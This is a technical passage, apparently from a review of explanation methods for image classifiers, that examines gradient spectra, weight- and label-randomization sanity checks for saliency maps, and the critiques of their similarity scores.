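Godfrey and colleagues measured the input gradient before and after training. In most of their untrained networks, the gradient's amplitude was roughly the same at all frequencies. The exceptions were the residual networks and the deeper VGG networks for Imagenette, so an architecture can shape the spectrum before training.

After training, the spectrum depended on the training images. The researchers trained VGG networks on CIFAR-10 and on a version with the lowest quarter of the frequencies removed. Sensitivity generally decreased with frequency after training on the original images, but training on the filtered images produced a U-shaped curve with its minimum near the cutoff. The layers were the same in both cases, so the difference must come from the data. The decline after training on ordinary photographs agrees with the slightly lower slopes that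 Muzellec and colleagues found in the trained VGG16.

Godfrey and colleagues explain the effect of the data with a linear model trained with weight decay. The penalty multiplies the model's sensitivity to each frequency by approximately

τ/(τ + λ),

where τ is the variance of the training images at that frequency and λ is the strength of the penalty. If τ equals λ, the sensitivity falls by half. If τ is nine times smaller than λ, only a tenth remains. Natural photographs vary little at high frequencies, so the penalty reduces sensitivity there most. The theory did not predict everything. In residual networks, for example, stronger weight decay did not bring the spectrum closer to that of the training images.

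A change during training does not always reflect a pattern in the data, either. The filtered images contained no variation at the lowest frequencies, yet most of the nonlinear networks became more sensitive to those frequencies than before training. The researchers suspected that the nonlinearities, small kernels and pooling were responsible. Someone who compared a trained network only with its untrained copy could mistake this increase for structure learned from the data. Removing the suspected pattern from the training data and training again is a stronger test.

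Krishnamachari and colleagues found similar differences between datasets using a single architecture, ResNet50. After ordinary training, the network was most sensitive to high frequencies on CIFAR-10 and to low frequencies on SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers. Training on adversarial images shifted its sensitivity towards low frequencies on every dataset they tested.

They also trained ResNet50 with a penalty on the share of gradient power above about 37 cycles in a 224-pixel image. This network was most sensitive to low frequencies, and its accuracy on 25 ImageNet classes was 84.4%, compared with 84.6% without the penalty. On CIFAR-10, where the cutoff was lower in proportion to the image size, accuracy fell from 94.9% to 87.1%. Ordinary training may leave most of the gradient's high-frequency content in place, but the same architecture can learn to suppress much of it when training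 penalizes it.

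## Randomizing the weights under an explanation method

Two maps with the same spectrum can highlight different parts of an image, so a researcher also needs to compare the maps themselves. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* introduced the weight randomization test, which compares a method's maps for the same image before and after random weights replace the trained ones. If the map stays the same, it is not evidence of what the network learned. A change shows that the map depends on the weights, although part of it may still come from the network's architecture.

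### The procedure

Adebayo and colleagues altered the network in four ways:

- Full randomization gives every weight a new random value, which leaves an untrained network.
- Cascading randomization starts with the layer that computes the class scores and works towards the input, one layer or block at a time, with a new map after each step.
- Layer-by-layer randomization replaces the weights of a single layer and keeps the trained weights everywhere else.
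- Label permutation shuffles the labels of the training images and trains a new network on them.

Cascading randomization shows how many layers, counting from the top, must be randomized before the map changes. Isolating the effect of a middle layer requires randomizing each layer separately, because in a cascade all the layers above it are random too.

Label permutation tests the data's influence more directly. With shuffled labels, a network can only memorize the training set. Adebayo and colleagues trained such networks to more than 95% accuracy on the training images, but the networks did no better than guessing on new images. If a method gives much the same map for such a network as for one trained on the true labels, the map does not explain how images relate to labels.

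The researchers ran the weight tests on Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, which they divided into 17 blocks. They ran both the weight and label tests on small convolutional and fully connected networks for MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST. They drew the new weights from a truncated normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.01. A uniform distribution gave the same results.

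### Two similarity scores

Spearman's rank correlation replaces each value in a map by its rank and computes the ordinary correlation between the two sets of ranks. For n values without ties, it equals

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where d is the difference between a pixel's ranks in the two maps. A score of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation and −1 means the reverse order.

Taking absolute values before comparing two maps can greatly change their rank correlation. The maps (4, −3, 2, −1) and (4, 3, −2, −1) have a rank correlation of 0.2, but their absolute values are identical, so the correlation becomes 1. Adebayo and colleagues reported correlations both with and without absolute values.

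The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares two images one small window at a time. For windows x and y,

SSIM = (2μₓμᵧ + c₁)(2σₓᵧ + c₂) / ((μₓ² + μᵧ² + c₁)(σₓ² + σᵧ² + c₂)),

where μ is the mean brightness, σ² the variance, σₓᵧ the covariance, and c₁ and c₂ are small constants that prevent division by zero. The final score is the average over all windows, and identical images score 1. Adebayo and colleagues used windows five pixels wide.

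Comparing real maps with random noise gave a baseline for a low score. Spearman and SSIM scores were all within about 0.001 of zero. This baseline suits the plain gradient but not every method, because some methods would produce similar maps even from two unrelated gradients.

### Which maps changed

| Method | After randomizing weights | After permuting labels |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, SmoothGrad | Map changes | Map changes substantially |
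| Grad-CAM | Map changes | Map changes and becomes more disconnected |
| Gradient times input, Integrated Gradients | Outline of the input remains, signs change | Outline of the input remains, signs change |
| Guided backpropagation | Map hardly changes | Map changes somewhat, but most of the digit keeps positive values |

Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a guided backpropagation map, also hardly changed in the weight tests.

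The results for Integrated Gradients and gradient times input depended on the similarity metric. In one example from Inception v3, a bird remained recognizable in the maps after the researchers randomized several blocks. The SSIM and the rank correlation of absolute values also indicated that the maps still resembled the originals, but the signed rank correlation fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized.

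The result for Grad-CAM also depends on which similarity score is used. Its maps changed visibly, but on Inception v3 its SSIM scores were among the highest, close to those of guided backpropagation. One likely reason is that Grad-CAM maps are coarse and smooth. When two windows are almost flat and equally bright, the constants in the SSIM formula dominate and the score is close to 1.

The original results for guided backpropagation understate how much its maps change when weights are randomized. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) report in *When Explanations Lie* that a bug in the original code kept the maps identical even when the randomization reached the early layers. With the bug fixed, randomizing the last layer still has no visible effect, but randomizing the early layers does change the maps. The same bug may have affected a medical example from Adebayo and colleagues, which used a network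 that estimates children's ages from skeletal X-rays. They found the guided backpropagation maps from the trained network virtually indistinguishable from those of a completely random one.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021) dispute how much such tests can establish, arguing that the choice of task confounds the results.

### How the input gets into the map

Multiplying by the input is enough to explain why the outlines survive. An MNIST image has a black background, which the network receives as zeros. Suppose part of a row has the values (0, 0, 1, 1, 0). With a random gradient of (0.3, −2, 1.1, −0.7, 0.4), gradient times input gives (0, 0, 1.1, −0.7, 0). A different gradient would change the two nonzero values but not the zeros, so the stroke stays visible whatever the weights are. Integrated Gradients with a black baseline also gives zero wherever the image is black.

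Photographs contain fewer zeros, but bright pixels still tend to get larger values than dark ones. Adebayo and colleagues multiplied ImageNet photographs by pairs of unrelated random vectors and found that the two products looked similar. If a network's gradient looks like noise, multiplying it by the input may give little more than a noisy copy of the photograph.

This effect led to a dispute about the size of the problem. An earlier workshop paper, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018), had concluded that random and trained networks produce similar explanations, both visually and by rank correlation of absolute values. Sundararajan and Taly (2018) replied in *A Note about* that the result for Integrated Gradients was due to the absolute values and the black pixels.

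Nearly 80% of the pixels in a typical MNIST image are black. These pixels receive zero attribution in every network, so they tie for the lowest rank in both maps after taking absolute values. If 80% of the entries are zero in both maps and the rest are unrelated, the rank correlation is about 0.98. With 50% zeros, it is still about 0.86.

Sundararajan and Taly then left out the black pixels. The correlation of absolute values dropped sharply when they randomized the output layer and levelled off at around 0.4. Brightness explains the remaining correlation, since the pixels in a stroke vary from dim to bright and both maps contain the same variation. Attributions from random gradients multiplied by the same digit had an average correlation of 0.424. That score is a better baseline for Integrated Gradients on MNIST than the near-zero score for pure noise. When they kept all the pixels and the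 signs, the correlation fell to zero.

They also recommended showing positive and negative attributions in separate colours. In their examples, the trained network's maps highlighted whole strokes, while the randomized network's maps split them into positive and negative pieces. Software that stretches every map to the full range of brightness hides another difference. In the examples, the sum of the attributions approached zero as the randomization progressed, but the stretched maps looked as intense as before.

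Sundararajan and Taly said they had not shown that the method was trustworthy, and they tested only Integrated Gradients on MNIST. Adebayo and colleagues later reported signed correlations as well. Their results confirm that the signs depend on the weights, and that a person looking only at absolute values could mistake a map from a randomized network for a reasonable explanation. For both methods, then, the pattern of signs inside an object's outline may be evidence of learning, but the outline itself is not.

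### Edges from a random filter

An untrained network can also produce outlines without any multiplication by the input. Adebayo and colleagues give the example of a network that applies one 3 × 3 filter to a greyscale image, followed by a ReLU at each position and a sum over all positions. Let aᵢⱼ be 1 if the unit at position (i, j) is active and 0 if it is not. Away from the borders, the gradient is

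∂f/∂xᵢⱼ = Σₖ Σₗ aᵢ₊ₖ,ⱼ₊ₗ wₖₗ,

where k and l run from −1 to 1. The brightness of the pixel does not appear in the formula. The gradient depends only on which of the nine nearby units are active, so for a given filter it can take at most 2⁹ = 512 different values.

Suppose every row of the image has the values 1, 1, 1, 1, 5, 5, 5, 5, so there is a vertical edge in the middle. Only the sums of the filter's columns then matter. Let each unit compute twice the brightness to its left, plus the brightness at its own position, minus twice the brightness to its right. If the image continues unchanged on both sides, the results are

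| | | | | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Pre-activation | 1 | 1 | 1 | −7 | −3 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Active | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gradient | 1 | 1 | −1 | −2 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

The gradient is 1 in both uniform areas, despite the difference in brightness, and changes only near the edge, though nobody trained the filter to detect edges. If the image went from bright to dark instead, every unit would be active and the gradient would be 1 everywhere, so this filter outlines only some edges.

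This network is a better model of guided backpropagation than of the plain gradient in a deep network. The output is a sum, so every unit receives a gradient of 1 and guided backpropagation has no negative entries to remove. The two methods therefore give the same map. In a deep network, the incoming gradients have both signs, so guided backpropagation removes the negative ones and the two maps can differ greatly.

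### Guided backpropagation as image recovery

In *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (2018), Nie, Zhang and Patel analysed a network with one layer of random convolutional filters, a ReLU and a random fully connected layer that computes the class scores. They proved that, with enough filters, guided backpropagation approximately returns the input image, while the plain gradient is close to random noise.

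Consider one patch y of the image and a filter w whose entries are independent normal values with mean 0 and standard deviation c. About half of all such filters respond positively to the patch, and these point more or less in its direction. Their sideways components cancel on average, which leaves

E[w · 1(w·y > 0)] = (c/√(2π)) · y/‖y‖,

where 1(w·y > 0) is 1 if the filter is active and 0 otherwise. Guided backpropagation adds up the active filters with coefficients that are never negative, so the total points towards the patch. In the plain gradient, positive and negative coefficients are equally likely and the contributions mostly cancel.

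For example, suppose a network contains the filters (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), each twice, once with an outgoing weight of 1 and once with −1. On the patch (2, 0), only (1, 1) and (1, −1) are active. In the plain gradient, the two copies of each active filter cancel, so the result is zero. Guided backpropagation drops the copies with negative weights and adds the other two, which gives (2, 0), the patch itself.

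The full proof also assumes that all patches have the same length ‖y‖. Without this assumption, every patch contributes equally regardless of its brightness. If all pixel values are positive, a uniform dark area and a uniform bright one then look the same in the map, and the boundary between them stands out. This may partly explain why the maps look like edge drawings.

The recovery requires small filters because the number of filters needed grows with the number of values each one covers. For a 3 × 3 filter on a colour image, Nie and colleagues estimate that roughly a thousand are enough for an error of 0.1. In a fully connected network, each unit covers the whole image. Even with 70,000 hidden units and an image only 64 pixels wide, guided backpropagation gave a less recognizable picture than it did for a convolutional network with 64 filters. The clean picture therefore depends on the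 convolutional architecture as well as the backward rule.

Max pooling has a similar effect on DeconvNet, an older method that removes negative gradients at each ReLU but ignores which units were active in the forward pass. The researchers found that DeconvNet maps of a random network without pooling were noise, since inactive filters contribute as much as active ones. When they added a max-pooling layer, the input became recognizable, because the largest value in each window usually belongs to an active unit. But a window can contain several active units or none, so the largest value doesn't always identify the active units. The researchers suggest that this causes the texture-like artifacts in DeconvNet maps.

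Training changes these maps mainly by removing parts of the picture. Trained filters in the first layer respond to edges, so flat patches tend to drop out, and later convolutional layers filter out more of the background. Nie and colleagues loaded the trained weights of VGG-16 up to a chosen layer and left the rest random. The background gradually disappeared as they included more trained convolutional layers, but adding the trained fully connected layers made almost no difference. Guided backpropagation can therefore reveal something about the learned convolutional filters, but very little about why the network chose a particular class.

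Guided backpropagation and DeconvNet also produced nearly the same maps for different classes. Averaged over 10,000 images, the distance between the maps for two randomly chosen classes was much larger for the plain gradient than for either of these methods. In another test, the researchers altered a photograph of a panda so slightly that it looked the same, but VGG-16 classified it as a busby, a tall fur hat. Only the plain gradient changed noticeably. This test is weaker evidence that the gradient reflects the class, because kinks can make the gradient change after a tiny alteration even when the class stays the same.

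Nie and colleagues also noticed grid-like textures in the maps from ResNet-50 and suspected that the skip connections caused them. A more specific explanation, which they did not test, is that the textures come from the 1 × 1 convolutions with a stride of 2 in some of those connections.

### Why later layers lose their influence

Sixt and colleagues found the same insensitivity in several methods that replace the gradient with a relevance score. A common rule, known as the z⁺-rule, divides the relevance of each unit among its inputs in proportion to their positive contributions:

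rᵢ = Σⱼ ([wᵢⱼhᵢ]⁺ / Σₖ [wₖⱼhₖ]⁺) rⱼ.

Here hᵢ is the activation of input i, wᵢⱼ is its weight to unit j, and [z]⁺ is max(z, 0). Deep Taylor Decomposition, Excitation Backpropagation and one version of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) use this rule. Passing relevance back through a layer multiplies it by a matrix with no negative entries. The researchers proved that, under mild conditions, a long product of such matrices approaches a rank-one matrix, which turns every vector into a multiple of the same vector. The later layers can therefore change only the scale or sign of the map.

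Suppose each layer has two units, and each unit passes three quarters of its relevance to the matching unit below and one quarter to the other. If all the relevance starts at the first unit, the values after one, two and three layers are (0.75, 0.25), (0.625, 0.375) and (0.5625, 0.4375). Starting at the second unit swaps the two numbers in each pair. After ten layers, both starting points give (0.50, 0.50) to two decimal places, so the map no longer shows which unit the relevance came from.

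Negative matrix entries can prevent this convergence. For example, a rotation matrix with negative entries keeps two perpendicular vectors perpendicular through any number of layers. The plain gradient involves weights of both signs, and the researchers note that it does not converge this way. DeepLIFT, which compares activations with those for a reference input, was the only modified backpropagation method that passed their test. Its rule lets positive and negative relevance affect each other, and when the researchers removed that interaction, DeepLIFT converged like the other methods.

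"When Explanations Lie" measured how closely relevance vectors converge as they are passed back through a network, using 200 ImageNet images with VGG-16 and ResNet-50. The test left the weights unchanged and passed back two unrelated random relevance vectors from a late layer. For almost all the modified backpropagation methods, the cosine similarity between the two vectors reached at least 0.99. A separate test compared maps for the correct class with maps for a random class. The converging methods had SSIM scores very close to 1, and the other methods scored between 0.4 and 0.8. In one example, LRP with the z⁺-rule gave practically the same map for "Persian cat" as for "King Charles spaniel".

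The speed of convergence depends on the architecture. In a series of 1 × 1 convolutions, relevance mixes between channels but never moves to another position, so the maps can still differ in how much relevance each position receives. Overlapping kernels spread relevance between positions, and fully connected layers spread it fastest.

Rank-one convergence does not directly explain guided backpropagation, because setting negative gradients to zero is not a matrix multiplication. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (Zheng, Sang and Xu, 2025) offers a theory for both groups of methods. It extends the argument about random filters and shows that the weights need not be normally distributed, as long as they point equally often in every direction. Replacing trained weights with random ones leaves enough filters on the same side as the input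 that their sum still resembles the input.

Zheng and colleagues tested this theory on VGG-16 by removing weights instead of randomizing them. In the convolutional layers they kept only the first row and column of each kernel, and in the linear layer they kept only 0.25% of the inputs. The maps lost much of their content, whereas randomizing the same layers had changed them far less. The maps therefore depend on a wide variety of active filters, even if the exact values of the weights matter little. They present the result as evidence against the rank-one explanation, but removing so many weights probably creates columns of zeros, which the convergence theorem excludes.

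They also found that, for guided backpropagation and the related methods, the cosine similarity between each map and the input image was higher for a random VGG-16 than for a trained one. A map's close resemblance to the image is therefore not evidence that the network has learned anything, and for these methods it may suggest that the network has not.

### Architecture as a prior

A map that doesn't depend on the weights may still contain information about the architecture. Even without training, a network's layers are biased toward some kinds of image structure, which Adebayo and colleagues call the architecture's prior. They point out that researchers have removed noise from a picture, or filled in its missing parts, by fitting a randomly initialized network to that picture alone. Their workshop paper also cites a random convolutional network whose features gave a 2% test error on MNIST.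 They conjectured that explanations look alike before and after training because they are dominated by low-level features, which the architecture strongly shapes.

"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" recommends using a map that doesn't depend on the learned weights only for tasks where knowing the architecture is enough. Such a map could help a researcher study which details of an image the early layers preserve, for instance, but not why a classifier chose one diagnosis over another.

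Even this use needs further evidence, since a method can fail the randomization test without reflecting the architecture. An edge detector does not use the network, so it gives the same picture for every network. Adebayo and colleagues found that its output looked strikingly similar to some saliency maps. To show that a map describes the architecture's prior, a researcher would have to change the architecture and see the map change. Guided backpropagation partly meets this condition, because it recovers the image in a random convolutional network but not in a fully connected network of realistic size.

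### Architectural artifacts in methods that pass

The plain gradient passes the weight randomization test, yet it can contain a strong grid pattern. The test randomizes the weights but keeps the same layers, so a grid from a strided convolution appears before and after randomization. The grid may barely affect the similarity scores.

Suppose two gradient maps contain independent normal values with mean zero, and the variances in every 2 × 2 block have the ratio 1 : 2 : 2 : 4, as expected from a 3 × 3 convolution with a stride of 2. The rank correlation between the signed values is zero on average, even though both maps have the same grid. The ordinary correlation between the absolute values is only about 0.09.

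A much stronger artifact can go unnoticed too. If the same three quarters of the pixels have zero gradient in both maps, and the other values are unrelated and equally likely to be positive or negative, the signed rank correlation is again zero on average, but the rank correlation of the absolute values is about 0.97. Someone who reported only the signed correlation would conclude that the map depends entirely on the weights, although the layers alone determine which pixels are zero.

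Muzellec and colleagues provide some practical evidence of this limit. They repeated the randomization test after filtering high frequencies out of the gradients, and the results did not change. The test is therefore a poor measure of how much high-frequency noise a method's maps contain. Similarly, Grad-CAM's maps change with the weights, but the last layer's grid still fixes the edges of their square blocks.

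Passing the weight randomization test also does not show that the weights reflect the data. The gradient of a linear classifier is its weight vector, so the map changes completely when the weights do, even if the original weights were random too. Label permutation comes closer to testing the influence of the data, but it requires a new training run, which can change a map by itself. Woerl and colleagues found large differences between the gradient maps of networks trained on the same images with the same labels. A useful control for the label test is a second network trained on the true labels. If its maps differ from the original ones as much as the permuted-label network's maps do, the change under permuted labels is not evidence that the maps reflect the relationship between images and labels.

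## Choosing the randomization and the similarity score

A method can pass a weight randomization test in one study and fail it in another, because studies differ in how they randomize the network, process the maps and score their similarity. Critics of the original test mostly accept that a map should change when the weights do, but they dispute how much it should change and whether the usual scores measure that.

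### Signs and scale

Taking absolute values can reverse the result of the comparison. If randomization changes a map from (3, −1, 2, −4) to (−3, 1, −2, 4), the rank correlation between the two maps is −1 with signed values but 1 with absolute values.

It is better to keep the signs if they carry meaning, as they do in Integrated Gradients. But averaging signed correlations can mislead too. With the z⁺-rule, later layers can change only the scale or sign of the map. If randomizing them flips the sign in half of the trials, the correlations are 1 and −1 and average to 0, although the pattern never changed. Also averaging the absolute values of the correlations reveals this.

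Rescaling can create differences between maps. In *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) criticize the original test for stretching each map between its own minimum and maximum, because these values vary almost arbitrarily between methods. For example, this stretching turns (4, 0, 0, −1) into (1, 0.2, 0.2, 0) and (1, 0, 0, −4) into (1, 0.8, 0.8, 0). The two middle pixels were zero in both maps but now differ by 0.6. The rescaling affects SSIM but not rank correlation. Dividing each map by the square root of its mean squared value avoids the problem, because zeros stay zero.

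Both kinds of rescaling discard the overall size of the attributions. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues, 2023) compared a detector trained on correct labels with one trained on random labels. In three examples, the largest values in the two networks' maps differed by a factor of more than ten trillion, yet the rescaled maps looked equally intense. Researchers should therefore also record the original size of the attributions in each map.

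### Noise lowers the score

The result can depend on whether maps are compared using SSIM or rank correlation. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, tested Integrated Gradients on an Inception network with and without the final multiplication by the input. As they randomized the network from the top layer down, SSIM was roughly twice as high with the multiplication as without it. Rank correlation fell to about zero for both versions as soon as they randomized the last layer. The multiplication copies outlines from the photograph into the map, which raised SSIM but not rank correlation. The researchers recommend comparing maps with and without the multiplication, which shows how much structure it adds.

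A low score is not necessarily good, however. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2023), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, proved that if the covariance between two maps cannot be negative, uncorrelated noise gives the lowest expected SSIM. For two unrelated windows with the same mean, SSIM equals

c₂ / (σₓ² + σᵧ² + c₂).

For maps scaled from 0 to 1, c₂ is usually 0.0009. Two unrelated windows then score 0.01 if both have a standard deviation of 0.2, but 0.82 if both are almost flat, with a standard deviation of 0.01. A method that produces noisy maps therefore appears far more sensitive to the weights than one that produces nearly flat maps.

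Noise can also hide a complete failure when similarity is measured by rank correlation. Suppose a map consists of a fixed pattern that ignores the weights, plus noise that has nine times the variance and differs from network to network. The ordinary correlation between the maps before and after randomization is 1/(1 + 9) = 0.1, even though the only stable part of the map did not change. A useful control is to alter the image imperceptibly and compare the maps that the same trained network produces for the two versions. If their similarity is also about 0.1, a score of 0.1 after randomization is no evidence that the weights matter.

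Hedström and colleagues proposed a remedy called Smooth MPRT (model parameter randomisation test). It adds random noise to copies of the image, averages their maps, and compares the averages. In the example above, averaging the maps from 50 copies with independent noise would raise the correlation from 0.1 to 0.85 and expose the fixed pattern.

Hedström and colleagues applied this test to seven methods on VGG-16 and ResNet-18. SSIM rose strongly for the plain gradient and SmoothGrad but hardly changed for guided backpropagation and LRP with the z⁺-rule, so noise does favour gradient methods in the original test. But this correction reduced the largest gap between methods by only about a tenth, from 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18. They also caution that the averaged map may not represent the noisy one that people use.

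### Grids can raise the score

Architectural artifacts can have the opposite effect. Padmanabhan and colleagues tested guided backpropagation and Integrated Gradients, each with and without SmoothGrad, on three object detectors, which draw boxes around objects and name them. On one of these, Faster R-CNN, guided backpropagation produced a checkerboard pattern after randomization. SSIM between the maps from the original and fully randomized models was comparatively high, which the researchers attributed to the checkerboard, even though it had shifted across the image.

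The layers can produce a grid with any weights, so this high score does not show that the method ignores the weights. Comparing maps for different photographs can help identify the cause. If a randomized network's map for one photograph is as similar to the trained network's map for an unrelated photograph as to its map for the same one, the shared structure does not come from the photograph. An edge detector would also fail the randomization test, but its maps would change with the photograph.

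The researchers also rated the maps by eye out of 7, deducting a point for visible artifacts. All four methods scored 7 on EfficientDet-D0 and 5 on SSD512. On Faster R-CNN, Integrated Gradients scored 5 and guided backpropagation scored 1. The researchers concluded that the result depends more on the detector than on the method. One reason is that EfficientDet-D0 has no ReLUs, so guided backpropagation gives the ordinary gradient there. We can therefore learn little about a method on one architecture by testing it on another.

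A method can pass or fail on the same maps, depending on the standard. Padmanabhan and colleagues state that every method passed because the maps changed, but in their captions they describe Faster R-CNN as failing.

### The order of randomization

Cascading randomization starts at the output and leaves the lower layers trained until late in the test. Binder and colleagues argue that even a faithful map should stay partly the same until then. If the trained lower layers do not respond to a pixel, no weights above them can make the output depend on it. They randomized everything above the twelfth layer of VGG-16 and computed LRP maps for five random draws. Lake water, skin and grass received little relevance both before and after randomization.

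Randomizing all the weights helps to explain regions of zero relevance. If a method without input multiplication gives a pixel zero relevance only while the lower layers keep their trained weights, training probably made those layers insensitive to that pixel. If the pixel's relevance stays at zero for every random draw, the architecture is the likely cause.

Large activations also tend to keep their influence. Suppose a randomized unit receives two groups of activations, and every value in the large group is at least K times every value in the small group. With normally distributed weights of mean zero, and given that the large group's contribution is positive, the probability that the small group contributes more is at most

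1/2 − (1/π) arctan(K/γ),

where γ is the square root of the number of small activations divided by the number of large ones. For groups of equal size and K = 10, this is about 3%. If the small group has 100 times as many members, it rises to 25%. Strongly activated regions are therefore likely to stay prominent in methods that multiply by the activations, such as gradient times input. The calculation covers a single unit, and the evidence for whole networks is experimental. It does not apply directly to the plain gradient, which does not multiply by the activations.

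Skip connections preserve still more. When Binder and colleagues randomized a single convolution in ResNet-34, the 1,000 class scores remained clearly correlated with the originals. The LRP map also stayed much the same, because most of it came through the skip connection. A map that changed completely would have misrepresented a network that had changed only a little, so researchers should check how much the outputs changed before judging the map.

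To avoid these problems, Hedström and colleagues recommend randomizing from the input upwards, or comparing only the trained and fully randomized networks. They add that the bottom-up order needs further study. This order has a clear drawback for methods that depend mostly on the early layers. Guided backpropagation, for example, could pass at an early step even though its maps hardly depend on the class.

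The choice of which layers to randomize should match the claim. If the claim is that a map reflects training in general, full randomization is the simplest choice. If the claim is that the map explains a particular class, it is better to randomize only the layer that computes the class scores, confirm that the scores changed, and also compare maps for different classes. Binder and colleagues explain why some similarity is still to be expected, but their reasons do not account for practically identical maps for a cat and a spaniel.

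### The distribution of the new weights

Adebayo and colleagues found no difference between normal and uniform weights, but the scale of the weights can matter more than the shape of their distribution. A 3 × 3 convolution with 256 input channels has 2,304 weights per unit. He initialization, which Binder and colleagues used, sets the standard deviation to √(2/2304), or about 0.03, so that signals stay roughly the same size through layers with ReLUs. The original test used 0.01. Without rescaling between layers, this would shrink the signal to about a third at each layer, and to less than a ten-thousandth after ten layers. If the biases keep their trained values, they may then determine which ReLUs are active, so that the gradient hardly depends on the image.

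Signals can also become too large. Kokhlikyan and colleagues used Xavier initialization, a similar scheme, and measured infidelity, the squared error of a map's predictions of how the output changes. For Integrated Gradients on Inception, the average over ten images was 2.8 before randomization, fell to 0.06 after the last layer was randomized, and reached 12.7 million partway through the cascade. They suggest that the random function was less smooth, which made the integral harder to approximate, and note that this depends on the randomization technique. Larger outputs may also have contributed, since scaling the outputs by 1,000 scales a squared error by a million.

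A sensible default is to redraw the weights from the network's original initialization scheme and recompute the batch normalization averages for the new weights. Another option is to shuffle the trained weights within each layer, which keeps their exact distribution but destroys their arrangement. Repeating the test with several random draws shows how much the score depends on chance.

### The choice of task

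In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argue that the standard image sets make some methods look insensitive. An MNIST image contains only a digit, so the maps for a trained network and a random one could both highlight the digit. That map would be correct for the trained network, so the similarity would not show that the method is insensitive.

In causal terms, the task is a confounder, because it determines both what the trained network learns and which images the researcher tests. The researchers therefore average over several tasks:

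Λ(x) = Σₜ [S(x; Mₜ) − S(x; M′)] · P(t | x),

where S is the map, Mₜ is a network trained on task t, M′ is an untrained network and P(t | x) is the probability of the task given the image. The original test uses only the term for the standard task.

They then designed tasks for which trained and random networks should have different maps. In one, they deleted the bottom half of about half the MNIST digits and trained a network to detect the incomplete images. Guided backpropagation gave clearly different maps for this network and a random one, even on intact digits. In another, they added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to each digit. They trained one network to classify the digit and another to classify the added shape, if any, and both reached 99% accuracy. Each network's maps highlighted the object it was trained to identify.

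The most realistic test used pairs of small photographs from ten ImageNet classes, such as an espresso beside a baboon. The classes formed two groups, and the correct label was always the class of the photograph from the first group. The researchers fine-tuned a ResNet18 to about 77% accuracy. Its guided backpropagation maps highlighted the espresso, while the maps from a random network and from the pretrained network before fine-tuning highlighted both photographs. The plain gradient also passed all these tests.

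These results show that guided backpropagation can respond to training, although the comparisons are visual and there are few examples. They are consistent with the earlier finding that trained convolutional filters remove parts of the picture from the map. They do not show that the method is informative for an ordinary photograph with one central object, where a map may look convincing whether or not the network has learned anything. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the test may be too weak to distinguish between the methods, since both passed.

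The type of data also matters. Kokhlikyan and colleagues fine-tuned the language model BERT to classify sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. Randomization changed the Integrated Gradients maps with or without the input multiplication, and their median cosine similarity to the originals was close to zero. BERT receives each word as a long list of numbers with no visible pattern. The researchers add up the attributions over this list to get one value per word, and positive and negative values tend to cancel.

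Short sentences also make the scores unreliable. For a seven-word sentence, the rank correlation between two unrelated maps has a standard deviation of 1/√6, or about 0.41, so a single sentence can easily appear to pass or fail by chance. Enlarged Grad-CAM maps have a similar problem, because a map with 50,176 pixels may be computed from only 49 values.

### Ranking methods by their scores

Binder and colleagues compared the randomization test with an occlusion test on three ImageNet classifiers, using 1,000 images. For the occlusion test, they took the 30 regions with the highest average attribution, replaced them one at a time with patches from a blurred copy of the image, and measured how far the class probability fell. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP clearly outperformed the plain gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients on this test, but guided backpropagation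 did worse than those three methods on the randomization test.

The randomization ranking may still be right despite this contradiction. Blurring removes edges and texture, and guided backpropagation highlights edges, so it could find the patches where blurring does damage even if its maps revealed little about the classifier. An edge detector would have been a good control. The researchers, several of whom helped develop LRP, acknowledge that occlusion tests are imperfect because they use implausible images. They conclude that similarity scores should be used only to check whether randomization has an effect, not to rank the methods that pass. They warn that tuning a method to lower its score may simply select a noisier version.

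Hedström and colleagues proposed a second revision, Efficient MPRT, which does not compare maps pixel by pixel. It sorts the values of each map into bins and calculates the entropy

ξ = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of values in bin i. The test score is the relative increase in entropy after full randomization. If 70% of a map's values fall into one of four bins and 10% into each of the others, the entropy is 0.94. If randomization spreads the values evenly, the entropy becomes 1.39 and the score is 0.47. Purely random maps have about the same entropy before and after, so they score near zero instead of appearing ideal.

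The new score has other weaknesses. It ignores position, so a map whose highlights move from a dog to the grass can have the same entropy as before. It also limits how high a method can score when its original map is already complex. A method whose original map has 95% of the maximum entropy cannot score above 0.05, even if randomization changes every pixel.

Efficient MPRT changed the ranking considerably, placing guided backpropagation above the gradient and SmoothGrad. No method was best in all four combinations of network and dataset, and in some, Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad or a version of LRP scored slightly worse than random maps.

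To compare the tests themselves, the researchers scored each from 0 to 1 on how stable its results were under slight disturbances and how much they changed under severe ones. In all 16 settings, at least one of the revised tests scored higher than the original, but many differences were small. The best scores ranged from 0.55 to 0.74, and the original test's from 0.52 to 0.69. The scores measure consistency, so a test could score well and still rank methods by the wrong property.

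### Passing with a misleading map

Grad-CAM passes the weight randomization test, but it can highlight parts of an image that the network cannot use. In *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024) trained a VGG-like network with some connections after its last convolutional layer permanently set to zero. As a result, the bottom 54 rows of pixels, 24% of the image, could not affect the prediction. The network still classified 66.5% of ImageNet images correctly, compared with 71.5% for a version without the restriction.

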